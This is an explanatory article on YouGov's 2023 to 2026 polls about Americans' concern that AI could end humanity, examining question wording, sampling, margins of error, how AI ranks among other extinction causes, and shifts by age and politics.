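# Taylor Orth's YouGov reporting on AI and other possible causes of human extinction

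## What did YouGov ask Americans about the end of humanity in April 2023?

YouGov is a polling company that surveys people online. In April 2023 it ran two polls in the United States about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will end the human race. In both, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about it. The polls asked about human extinction, not a collapse of civilisation that some people might survive. YouGov ran the second poll within days of the first, partly in response to criticism of the first poll's questions. The second poll compared AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. YouGov published the comparison on 14 April under the headline *AI doomsday worries many Americans*.

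Taylor Orth covers national polling on news, politics, technology and society for YouGov. Her staff profile, YouGov's *Taylor Orth*, gives her title as director of survey data journalism and lists a PhD in sociology from Stanford University. It is less clear whether she wrote the April 2023 article. YouGov credits her and Carl Bialik, its US politics editor and vice president of data science (YouGov's *Carl Bialik*), as contributors to later pieces on AI, including YouGov (2024) on Americans' caution about the technology. Those credits are for other articles, so it is safest to attribute the April one to YouGov.

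In survey data journalism, the organisation that runs a poll also reports on it. Newspaper reporters usually cover polls whose questions somebody else wrote. At YouGov one person may do the whole job. Eli McKown-Dawson, formerly of YouGov America, wrote poll questions, designed questionnaires, analysed the data and wrote articles from it. This lets a team that learns of a fault in a question put a better one to the public within a week. The drawback is that the same people choose the wording and the result that goes in the headline. That matters a good deal for polls on AI, because results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their research review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*

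### The first poll

On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults three questions. An open letter from March 2023, the "pause letter", prompted the survey. Its signatories wanted AI researchers to stop developing certain large systems for at least six months.

YouGov (2023) first asked how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) groups the answers into 57% who thought it likely, 23% who thought it unlikely and 6% who believed it had already happened.

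YouGov then told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter and that the signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It asked whether respondents would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% moderately), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

YouGov then asked how concerned respondents were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of the adults who answered, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure. The first two groups make up the 46% who were "at least somewhat concerned".

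The order of the questions was a problem. Before respondents reached the concern question, they had considered machines more intelligent than themselves and had just read that a thousand experts saw profound risks to humanity. They had read nothing from anyone who disagreed with the letter. Survey researchers call this an order effect, in which an earlier question brings to mind ideas that influence the answer to a later one. It is most likely when people have no settled opinion, and few Americans probably had one about extinction by AI in the spring of 2023.

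YouGov also worded the concern question as if extinction by AI were a real possibility, and asked only how worried people were. Someone who thought the idea absurd could at most answer "not at all concerned".

The large sample did not protect against either problem. A poll of 20,810 people has very little random error, but they all answered the same questions in the same order, so any bias towards worry would have affected the entire sample.

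### What YouGov changed

The second poll surveyed 1,000 US adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023. YouGov revised the questionnaire in response to comments from journalists and social media users. YouGov said it wanted to avoid making respondents accept from the outset that AI could end humanity, and to avoid turning them against AI by mentioning a pause and profound risks before they answered.

Two changes addressed the complaint about question order. YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and it moved the pause question after the questions on extinction so that nobody read about the signatories' fears before rating their own. YouGov also tested three wordings of the pause question on randomly chosen groups.

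YouGov replaced the survey's old opening with questions about extinction from any cause. Respondents rated how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about it. The survey had not yet mentioned AI, so doing so could not have influenced these answers. About 18% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a thousand years, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

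That last figure is odd because it is lower than the 46% who later expressed concern about AI alone. Anyone who worries that AI will end the human race ought to worry at least as much that something will. Several other causes also drew more concern than extinction in general did. YouGov inferred that naming a cause makes people more likely to report concern, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than the broader event that contains it. For AI the gap is only three points, which is weak evidence by itself, but it does suggest that the later questions still had some influence on people's answers despite the new opening.

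AI then appeared as one of nine causes, alongside nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change, an act of God, an asteroid impact, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. YouGov drew up the list from several sources, including an earlier poll that asked people to name possible causes in their own words. A question about a single danger suggests that the pollster thinks it matters, and a list weakens that suggestion. A list also lets readers compare concern about AI with concern about the other causes, among which AI came fifth. But the other items can also influence how people judge AI, which may seem more serious next to nuclear weapons or fanciful next to an alien invasion.

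For each cause, YouGov now asked how likely it was to end humanity before asking how concerned people were, and offered "impossible" as an answer. The 10% of citizens who chose "impossible" for AI were not asked how concerned they were about it. These changes corrected the earlier wording, which had assumed that the danger existed.

The filter probably had little effect on the share of people who said they were concerned. People who consider extinction by AI impossible were unlikely to say they were worried about it in the first poll, and YouGov still reported concern as a share of all adult citizens, including those it had filtered out. But AI Impacts counts 40% as not concerned in the first poll and 47% in the second, and the second figure seems to include the "impossible" answers. If so, the unsure share fell from 13% to about 7%. Some people who would have said "not sure" in the first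 format may have chosen "impossible" in the second.

Switching from all adults to adult citizens removed no obvious bias. Other YouGov polls of the period also surveyed adult citizens, such as *Emerging Technology* (2023), which began later the same month. The two populations overlap heavily, but the switch makes comparison between the polls slightly less exact.

After all these changes, 18% of citizens were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% before. YouGov added that the research company Conjointly had asked the same question and got similar results.

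This is good evidence that the quotation from the pause letter did not create the concern, since removing it should otherwise have lowered the figure sharply. It is weaker evidence that order and wording made no difference, because YouGov changed everything at once. Dropping the mention of profound risks may have lowered concern while the list of catastrophes raised it, and the two effects would have offset each other. To separate them, YouGov would have had to randomly assign respondents in one poll to different versions of the questionnaire, as it did for the pause question.

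*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a 2023 academic survey that repeated YouGov's concern question and found 51.5% of respondents very or somewhat concerned. This differed from YouGov's result by five or six points, but the paper notes that the researchers could not test whether the gap was more than chance because they lacked detailed information on YouGov's results.

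### How YouGov chose and counted its respondents

YouGov recruited respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, rather than telephoning random households. Panelists differ from the public at least in being online and willing to answer questions. YouGov uses two procedures to make the sample resemble the country.

The first is sample matching. For the second poll, YouGov took a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. It didn't ask these people about AI, but looked for members of its own panel who resembled them. YouGov usually collects more interviews than it needs and keeps the best matches. In a 2018 survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, it gathered 2,387 responses and matched them down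 to 2,000, according to AI Impacts. GovAI (2019) called the resulting sample nationally representative, which is fair for the traits used in the matching.

Weighting corrects the differences between sample and population that remain after matching. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of the population but only 50% of the sample. Each of their answers then counts as 1.2 answers, and each graduate's answer counts as 0.8. YouGov weighted the second poll by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, party identification, and whether and how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. For party identification, it used each respondent's last answer before 15 March 2022, which keeps temporary shifts in party loyalty from changing the make-up of the sample.

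The margin of error measures the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance. Two random samples of 1,000 people will rarely give exactly the same percentage, even if nobody has changed their mind. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. About 95 samples in 100 will land within this distance of the true figure. With p at 0.46 and n at 1,000 the margin is 3.1 percentage points, in line with the "approximately 3%" that YouGov stated, so the 46% stands for something like 43% to 49%. For the 20,810 adults of the first poll the same formula gives 0.7 points. A true difference of about three points between the two polls could therefore have gone unnoticed, and "almost identical" should not be read more strictly than that.

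A poll's margin of error shrinks slowly as its sample grows, and halving it takes about four times as many people. YouGov gave a margin of 3.4 points for the 1,000 citizens in its *Emerging Technology* poll and 2.6 points for the 2,000 in its *Views on AI* (2023). Both margins are somewhat larger than the simple formula gives, as one would expect, because weighting makes a sample less precise. The margin is also larger for smaller groups within a poll. For 200 respondents of a particular age, for instance, it is roughly seven points.

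A margin of error does not account for leading questions, and its formula assumes that participants were selected at random, whereas people choose whether to join an opt-in panel. The margin is reliable only to the extent that matching and weighting make the panel resemble a random sample, and they can do this only for traits that YouGov has measured and included. These traits did not include use of AI tools. In the second poll, people who often used such tools were considerably more worried about extinction by AI than people who never did. If people who join online panels are also quicker to try new software, which seems plausible, the sample contained too many worried people and the true figure was below 46%.

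## Where did AI rank among the nine causes?

AI ranked fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood. The figures below are percentages of US adult citizens in YouGov's second poll. "At least somewhat likely" combines the top two answers, "very likely" and "somewhat likely", and the concern figures also combine the top two answers. The last column is likelihood minus concern, in percentage points.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely | Difference |
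|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | 70 | +4 |
| World war | 66 | 67 | +1 |
| Pandemic | 53 | 56 | +3 |
| Climate change | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| AI | 46 | 44 | −2 |
| Act of God | 42 | 62 | +20 |
| Asteroid impact | 37 | 50 | +13 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 | 36 | +5 |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 25 | 0 |

YouGov's article gives every concern figure but leaves out the likelihood figures for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid. Those three come from the full likelihood list on the website of 98 Rock, a radio station. The station's other six figures match YouGov's, so there is little reason to doubt these three. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, also places AI below asteroids and above infertility and aliens in YouGov's likelihood ratings.

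### Why AI ranks higher by concern than by likelihood

AI ranked fifth for concern but seventh for likelihood, only because an act of God and an asteroid impact overtook it. The other seven causes, including AI, came in the same order on both measures. 62% of citizens thought an act of God was likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about it, so at least 20% must have thought it likely without saying they were concerned. For an asteroid impact, the figure is at least 13%.

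About as many people worried about AI causing human extinction as thought it likely. Elsey and Moss report that 17% called it "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", each one point below the equivalent answer for concern. AI was the only cause that more people worried about than thought likely, although the two-point difference could easily be chance. The similar totals don't prove that the same people gave both answers, since some may have worried about extinction by AI while thinking it unlikely, and others the reverse.

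YouGov did not ask people to explain their answers, so any account of the difference is a hypothesis. One possibility is that people were thinking about different timescales. The likelihood question had no time limit, as Elsey and Moss point out, and even a rare event becomes probable if one waits long enough. Suppose an asteroid had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any given century. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance that it happens at least once is

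1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation, but a person can easily believe that a big asteroid will hit eventually without worrying about it now. AI was in the news that month, and people may have pictured it as a danger within their own lifetimes.

It is also possible that half the public overestimates the danger from asteroids, though that would not explain why so many of those people were unconcerned. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours described extinction by asteroid as even less likely than extinction by climate change, which it did not consider very likely either.

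An act of God may be a special case, because some believers expect the end of the world and do not fear it. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), named after the belief that God will take the faithful to heaven before the end, gives some support for this. In that poll of 1,101 citizens, 46% thought the world would end as the Book of Revelation predicts, but only 14% expected it to end in their lifetime. Asked how thinking about the end of the world made them feel, 17% said scared, 9% excited, 22% both equally and 52% neither. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to believe in the biblical prediction (68% against 34%) and more than twice as likely to feel at least partly excited (47% against 20%). The poll used a different sample more than two years later, and the end of the world in Revelation is not quite the same as an act of God that ends the human race. Still, the results suggest that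 people can expect the end of the world without worrying about it, either because they think it is far off or because their religion gives them hope.

People may also reserve their concern for dangers that somebody could prevent. Governments can avoid a nuclear war and companies can stop building an AI system, but nobody can stop an act of God. For nuclear weapons, world war, climate change and AI, the share of people who were concerned was close to the share who thought the danger likely. Alien invasion doesn't fit this explanation, because nobody can do much about aliens, yet exactly as many people were concerned about an invasion as thought it likely.

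Elsey and Moss note that respondents could have taken "concerned" to refer to how probable the outcome was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt about it. Severity alone cannot explain the answers, because extinction is about equally bad whatever the cause, yet concern ranged from 25% to 66%. Respondents probably mixed probability with anxiety, and the mixture may have differed between causes.

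### How firm is fifth place?

AI led an act of God by four points on concern. The poll's stated margin of about three points applies to a single percentage, and it doesn't settle whether a difference between two percentages is real. When the same people answer both questions, the uncertainty depends on how many of them were concerned about one cause but not the other. For a simple random sample the margin is

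margin = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where b is the share concerned about AI but not an act of God, c is the share concerned about an act of God but not AI, and n is the number of respondents.

YouGov's article does not give b and c. If the two concerns were unrelated, b would be about 0.27 and c about 0.23, giving a margin of 4.3 points, slightly more than AI's lead. But people concerned about one cause are clearly more likely to be concerned about others. YouGov found that 10% of citizens were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes and 17% about none of them. If the concerns were unrelated, fewer than one person in 300 would fall into either group. The true margin is therefore probably smaller, perhaps between three and four points, plus a little for weighting. AI probably did rank slightly above an act of God.

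AI's place behind climate change is fairly secure, because the six-point gap between them is larger than the margin of error even if the two concerns were unrelated. Its nine-point lead over asteroids is also fairly secure. AI therefore ranked fifth, or possibly sixth, by concern. Its seventh place by likelihood is firmer, because it trailed asteroids by six points and led a global inability to have children by eight.

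AI's rank also depends on how YouGov divided up the list, and could have changed even if opinions about AI had not. Nuclear weapons and world war overlap a good deal, since many people must imagine the next world war as a nuclear one. If YouGov had combined them, AI would have come fourth. 80,000 Hours wondered whether people knew that engineered pandemics seem especially dangerous compared with natural ones. If YouGov had listed the two kinds separately and both had worried more people than AI did, AI would have come sixth.

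### What happens when people have to choose

YouGov's respondents rated each cause separately, so they could call any number of them likely. The nine likelihood figures add up to 463%, so the average respondent thought between four and five causes were at least somewhat likely to end the human race. AI does much worse when people have to choose among the causes.

In April 2023, the same month as YouGov's polls, Elsey and Moss asked Americans which cause was most likely to lead to human extinction. They used 2,444 responses from Prolific, an online service that supplies survey participants, and adjusted the results with a statistical model to represent all US adults. They estimated that 4% would choose AI, the lowest share for any of the five named causes. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic ranked second to last with 8%.

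The 44% and 4% figures can both describe the same public because a rating question counts everyone above a certain level of belief, whereas a single choice counts only each person's top choice. For example, 100 people might all think nuclear war is very likely to end humanity and AI is somewhat likely to. If they rate each cause separately, all of them call AI at least somewhat likely. If they have to choose one cause, they all choose nuclear war and AI gets 0%. AI's results suggest that many people would rank it second or fourth but few would rank it first.

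A forced choice also makes the result for AI depend on what people think of the alternatives. Elsey and Moss found that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, and suggested that some Republicans chose it because they did not choose climate change. Someone who chose AI may therefore be no more worried about it than someone who chose another cause.

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three of eleven possible causes as the most likely to end humanity (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AI, listed as "robots / artificial intelligence", came fifth, chosen by 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). It was only one point ahead of an extreme volcanic eruption or tsunami (15%), and not far ahead of a religious apocalypse (12%) and the bees dying out (11%).

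When YouGov repeated the question six weeks later in its poll on the Rapture, AI got 12% and came seventh, behind the eruption or tsunami and a religious apocalypse. Respondents had just answered ten questions about God and the end of the world, which might have made them think of religion instead of technology. But the religious apocalypse rose by only two points, and chance could account for most or all of AI's four-point fall. The shares below the top four causes are so close that a small change alters their order.

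The limit on the number of answers explains part of AI's lower share, but probably not all of it. In the April 2023 ratings, AI received about 10% of all the "likely" answers across the nine causes. It received about 8% of all the choices in August 2025, and 4% when people could make only one. If the limit were the full explanation, AI's portion of the answers should have stayed roughly constant. The comparison is rough because the lists and dates differ. But the one-choice poll named only five causes, which should have raised AI's portion.

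### What people name without a list

Because a list can remind people of dangers they would not have thought of themselves, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to write in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024 and had 1,452 usable responses. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

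Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of such dangers, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people a similar open-ended question. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI.

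The best comparison for the British result is YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), for which Britons chose up to three causes from a list. AI got 17%, nearly twice its share in the open survey, even though people in the open survey nearly always gave three answers and YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Climate change, by contrast, had a larger share in the open survey, 58% against 38%. Being on the list therefore seems to have raised AI's share.

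Rethink Priorities tentatively suggested that people may not think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In either case, seeing AI on a pollster's list would make them more likely to choose it. The list may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys were also more than a year apart and YouGov set no 100-year limit.

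The share of people who choose AI from a list of causes is low but can rise. Among Britons polled by YouGov, it rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only cause on the list to gain support in the last 15 months of that period, when ChatGPT appeared and prominent researchers warned publicly about extinction.

The highest figures come from questions that asked only about AI. YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Both questions used softer wording than YouGov's 2023 question, since something can threaten humanity without ending it, so these shares are not directly comparable with the 46%.

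*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports what Americans said when YouGov asked them about AI again in 2026. YouGov does not appear to have repeated the comparison with the other eight causes, so the two lists from 2025 are the most recent guide to AI's rank. In another survey in early 2026, 41% were at least somewhat concerned about an unspecified "technology" ending the human race, whereas 66% had been worried about one technology, nuclear weapons, in 2023. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but the result also fits YouGov's earlier inference that naming a cause raises concern.

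## Who worried most about AI, and has that changed since 2023?

In April 2023, young adults and frequent users of AI tools were the Americans most concerned that AI would end the human race. By the spring of 2026 the age gap had closed, though the national level of concern was almost the same as three years earlier. YouGov has since reported a new gap, between liberals and conservatives.

### Age

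In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov had also found a strong age effect in the first poll.

The age gap was about as wide for climate change, an asteroid impact, an alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children as for AI. There was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. About two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, so the share must have been roughly the same in each age group. AI therefore came only about six points behind nuclear weapons among people under 30, but about 36 points behind among the oldest group.

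YouGov gives two explanations. The first is that younger people think extinction is nearer. 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people 65 and over. This can only be part of the answer, because the difference is 17 points and narrows when people consider longer periods. The second is that younger people are more concerned about extinction in general. Before the survey named any cause, 62% of adults under 30 and 29% of people 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race.

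These general figures are almost the same as the ones for AI, so the age gap probably had little to do with AI itself. But they don't explain why younger people worry more about extinction, or why the gap disappears for nuclear weapons. Only 29% of older people were concerned about extinction in general, but about two-thirds were concerned when YouGov asked about nuclear weapons. Perhaps people who grew up during the Cold War can picture a nuclear catastrophe more easily than one caused by AI, though YouGov did not test this.

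### How large does a gap have to be?

The second poll had only 1,000 respondents, and each age group was much smaller. YouGov's *Dire Political Scenarios* (2022), another poll of 1,000 citizens, included 207 people under 30 and 210 aged 65 and over. The groups in April 2023 were probably about the same size. The margin of error for a difference between two separate groups is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

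where p and n mean the same as before and the subscripts mark the two groups. With 60% of 207 people and 30% of 210, the margin is 9.1 points. Weighting makes it wider. For a 2026 poll YouGov stated a margin of 3.8 points where the simple formula gives 3.0, which is nearly 30% more. The same allowance here gives a margin of about 12 points, so the true age gap was probably somewhere between 18 and 42 points. It was certainly not an accident of sampling.

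A five-point gap between groups of this size would be weak evidence of a real difference. If 48% of one group of 200 were concerned and 43% of another, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, even before weighting. YouGov would need nearly 800 people in each group to distinguish a five-point gap from chance, and well over 1,000 after weighting.

### People who use AI

Concern varied nearly as much by AI use as by age. In the second poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

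Age could explain part of this, because young people use AI more. In March 2025, YouGov found that 50% of adults under 30 used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 23% of older adults. Among those under 30, 18% had never used them, compared with 43% of people 65 and over.

By a rough calculation, age might explain about seven points of the 26-point gap in concern between weekly AI users and people who never used AI. The calculation assumes that only age affects concern, and that adults under 30 and adults 65 and over each make up about a fifth of the population. For the national figure to be 46%, about 47% of those aged 30 to 64 must then have been concerned. On the 2025 pattern of use, about 36% of weekly users were under 30 and 6% were 65 or over, compared with about 12% and 28% of people who never used AI. Age alone would then make 51% of weekly users and 44% of people who never used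 AI concerned.

So age probably accounts for about a quarter of the difference. It could be somewhat more, since people who used AI often in early 2023 may have been younger than those who did so in 2025.

YouGov also found that frequent AI users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). This result doesn't show whether AI use or youth explains differences in concern about AI, because there was no age gap for nuclear weapons either.

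Some of the remaining gap may come from people who had no opinion. Frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about pausing AI development. If the same was true of the extinction question, more of them would have counted as concerned simply because more had an opinion.

People who know more about AI also seem to be more concerned about it. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Respondents judged their own knowledge, and YouGov did not test it.

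Most frequent users are optimistic about AI in general. In March 2025, 56% of weekly users expected it to have a positive effect on society and 17% a negative one. Among everyone else, 19% expected a positive effect and 50% a negative one. People who think AI is powerful enough to do a lot of good may find it easier to believe that it could end humanity. Users' fears may also have faded between 2023 and March 2025.

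### Sex, race, region and party in 2023

The first poll measures small differences more reliably because it had more than 20,000 respondents. With about 10,000 men and 10,000 women, even a two-point gap between them would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Men and women gave similar answers in that poll, as did people in different regions and supporters of different parties. Black adults appeared somewhat more concerned than white or Hispanic adults. The parties also differed little in a YouGov survey of registered voters in August 2023, in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

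### Concern fell and then recovered

YouGov has repeated the concern question several times. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the November 2023 result, and Nanji reports the late 2024 figure. YouGov (2025) covers June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) has the most recent national result with full details.

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | At least somewhat concerned |
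|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | not given | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Concern fell after 2023 and then returned to about its old level. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is much too large to be chance. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than its margin of error, but the nine-point rise from late 2024 to the spring of 2026 is clear. The difference between 43% and 45% is too small to mean anything by itself.

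The polls don't show why concern about extinction fell and then recovered. In April 2023 the pause letter was only weeks old, and concern may have fallen as the subject left the news. It recovered as people became more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% that June. But concern about extinction hardly moved during the first part of that rise, so general pessimism explains at most part of the recovery.

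The later surveys also asked about extinction after many other questions on AI. In March 2025 respondents had just rated 15 possible harms, such as deepfakes and job losses, and in 2026 they had also considered conscious AI and the use of deadly force. These questions may have raised the later figures, but they cannot explain why concern was so low in March 2025.

### What happened to the age gap?

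In the spring of 2026, 43% of adults under 30 and 44% of people 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned. People aged 45 to 64 had the highest figure, 48%, but it was too close to the others to count as a real difference.

Since the second poll, concern had fallen by 17 points among the young and risen by 14 points in the oldest group. The margin of error on each change, allowing for weighting, is about 11 or 12 points, so both changes are probably real. The national figure stayed the same because the two changes cancelled out.

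Some of the earlier age difference remained in 2026. Among adults under 30, 8% were "not at all concerned", compared with 17% of people 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to be unsure (22% against 15%). Excluding those who were unsure, 55% of the younger group and 52% of the older group were concerned, a much smaller gap than in 2023.

By March 2025, older Americans were more wary of AI in general than younger ones. When YouGov asked people that month how they felt about advances in AI, 66% of those 65 and over chose "concerned" as one of their answers, compared with 29% of those under 30. A year later, the figures were 53% and 39%. This wariness may help explain why older people caught up with younger people in worrying about extinction, but it does little to explain why younger people became less worried.

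Men and women were still about equally concerned in 2026 (45% and 46%), and the four regions ranged only from 43% to 48%. Overall concern was also similar among white (43%), Black (45%) and Hispanic (47%) respondents. But 14% of white respondents were "very concerned", compared with 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents. These gaps are slightly larger than the margin of error, given that the Black and Hispanic groups had about 150 people each.

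### Liberals and conservatives

In September 2026, YouGov reported that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned in 2023, but 17 points less likely in 2026.

YouGov's summary of these results gives no sample sizes, but the 19-point rise among liberals is hard to attribute to chance. Even if only 150 liberals had answered each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points after weighting.

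The spring 2026 poll had shown a much smaller political difference, with 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents concerned. The gap between the two parties was well within the margin of error, but independents really were less concerned than Democrats, partly because more of them were unsure (22% against 12%).

Both results could be true, because many Democrats call themselves moderate, and a rise mainly among liberals would be less visible among Democrats as a whole. Liberal opinion may also have moved quickly between April and September. If liberals are a little over a quarter of adults, their rise since 2023 would by itself lift the national figure by about five points, yet in April 2026 that figure was no higher than in 2023. Either other people had become less concerned, or much of the rise came after April.

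Other questions from 2026 also divided the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. That question covered every kind of risk, from lost jobs to extinction, so it cannot confirm the split on extinction. When YouGov asked earlier in the year about an unspecified technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Given these results and the figures for liberals, AI was probably becoming a partisan subject in 2026, which it had not been in 2023.

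### Polls with other wordings

Several recent polls have produced much higher or lower figures, but they asked different questions and do not belong in the same trend. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents called both statements likely. A person can consistently believe both if, for example, they expect humans to use AI as a weapon, but some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they saw.

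On its softer question about a threat to human survival, Quinnipiac University Poll reported in September 2026 that 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Many of those respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

The lowest figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only 2% both named it and thought extinction by AI likely.

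## Do the wording and presentation support the conclusions drawn?

YouGov's results support the headline's limited claim that AI worries many Americans. They give less support to the article's statements that Americans see AI as a major threat to humanity and that their answers are an example of the conjunction fallacy. The poll also doesn't show how likely people think AI is to cause human extinction, or how much they worry about it day to day.

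### The headline and its retellings

The headline continued "So does apocalypse from climate change, nukes, war, and more". *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) credits the article to Carl Bialik and Taylor Orth, so Orth very probably co-wrote it.

AI comes first in the headline although it ranked fifth in the poll, but people who read only the headline still learn that AI was one danger among several. YouGov also opened the article with AI, reporting that nearly half of Americans were concerned about it, but said in the next sentence that at least four other causes concerned even more people. It gave the ranking further down as context.

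"Many" is a reasonable description of the 46% who were concerned. But "a major threat to humanity", YouGov's phrase for how Americans perceive AI, is stronger than the answers support. Most of the 46% were only somewhat concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about AI without seeing it as a major threat.

Others who retold the results changed the answers slightly. 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* changed "at least somewhat likely" to "a good chance", which sounds more probable. At the bottom of the same list, the radio station wrote that 25% thought an alien invasion "possible", although these people had given the same answers as those it described as seeing a good chance of nuclear extinction. The share who thought an invasion possible was almost certainly higher, since YouGov had a separate answer for "impossible". The station also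 wrote that 18% think humanity will be gone within ten years, but those people had only called it at least somewhat likely.

80,000 Hours was more careful and introduced the 46% with "if we take the results at face value". It called the figure surprisingly high and suggested that people who talk about the dangers of AI might no longer need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. But it reported the answer "somewhat concerned" as "concerned". It also said that extinction by AI was quickly becoming a common concern, which a single poll cannot show. In YouGov's later polls, concern fell until late 2024.

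### What does "concerned" mean?

The main objection to the concern question is that it is ambiguous. Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may be rating how likely extinction by AI is, how terrible it would be or how anxious they feel.

People also tend to treat survey questions like questions in a conversation, and guess what the other person wants to know. Some may feel that answering "not at all concerned" to a question about the end of the human race would sound callous. This would raise reported concern about every cause.

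The responses to YouGov's likelihood question partly answer the objection, because about as many people thought extinction by AI was likely as were concerned about it. But YouGov did not report how many people gave both answers. A cross-tabulation would have shown how closely concern was related to perceived likelihood.

Severity may explain some of the differences between causes, although it cannot explain the answers alone. Coleman and colleagues found that people consider a painful extinction worse than a painless one, and a nuclear war would be a more painful end than a global inability to have children.

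They also found that many people do not consider extinction bad. In their two surveys of Americans on this question, 69% and 66% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% said it would be good. So some of YouGov's unconcerned respondents may have thought extinction likely but not minded it.

To measure anxiety separately, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so the share who regularly worried about extinction was probably even smaller. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely linked to worry than believing in extinction was.

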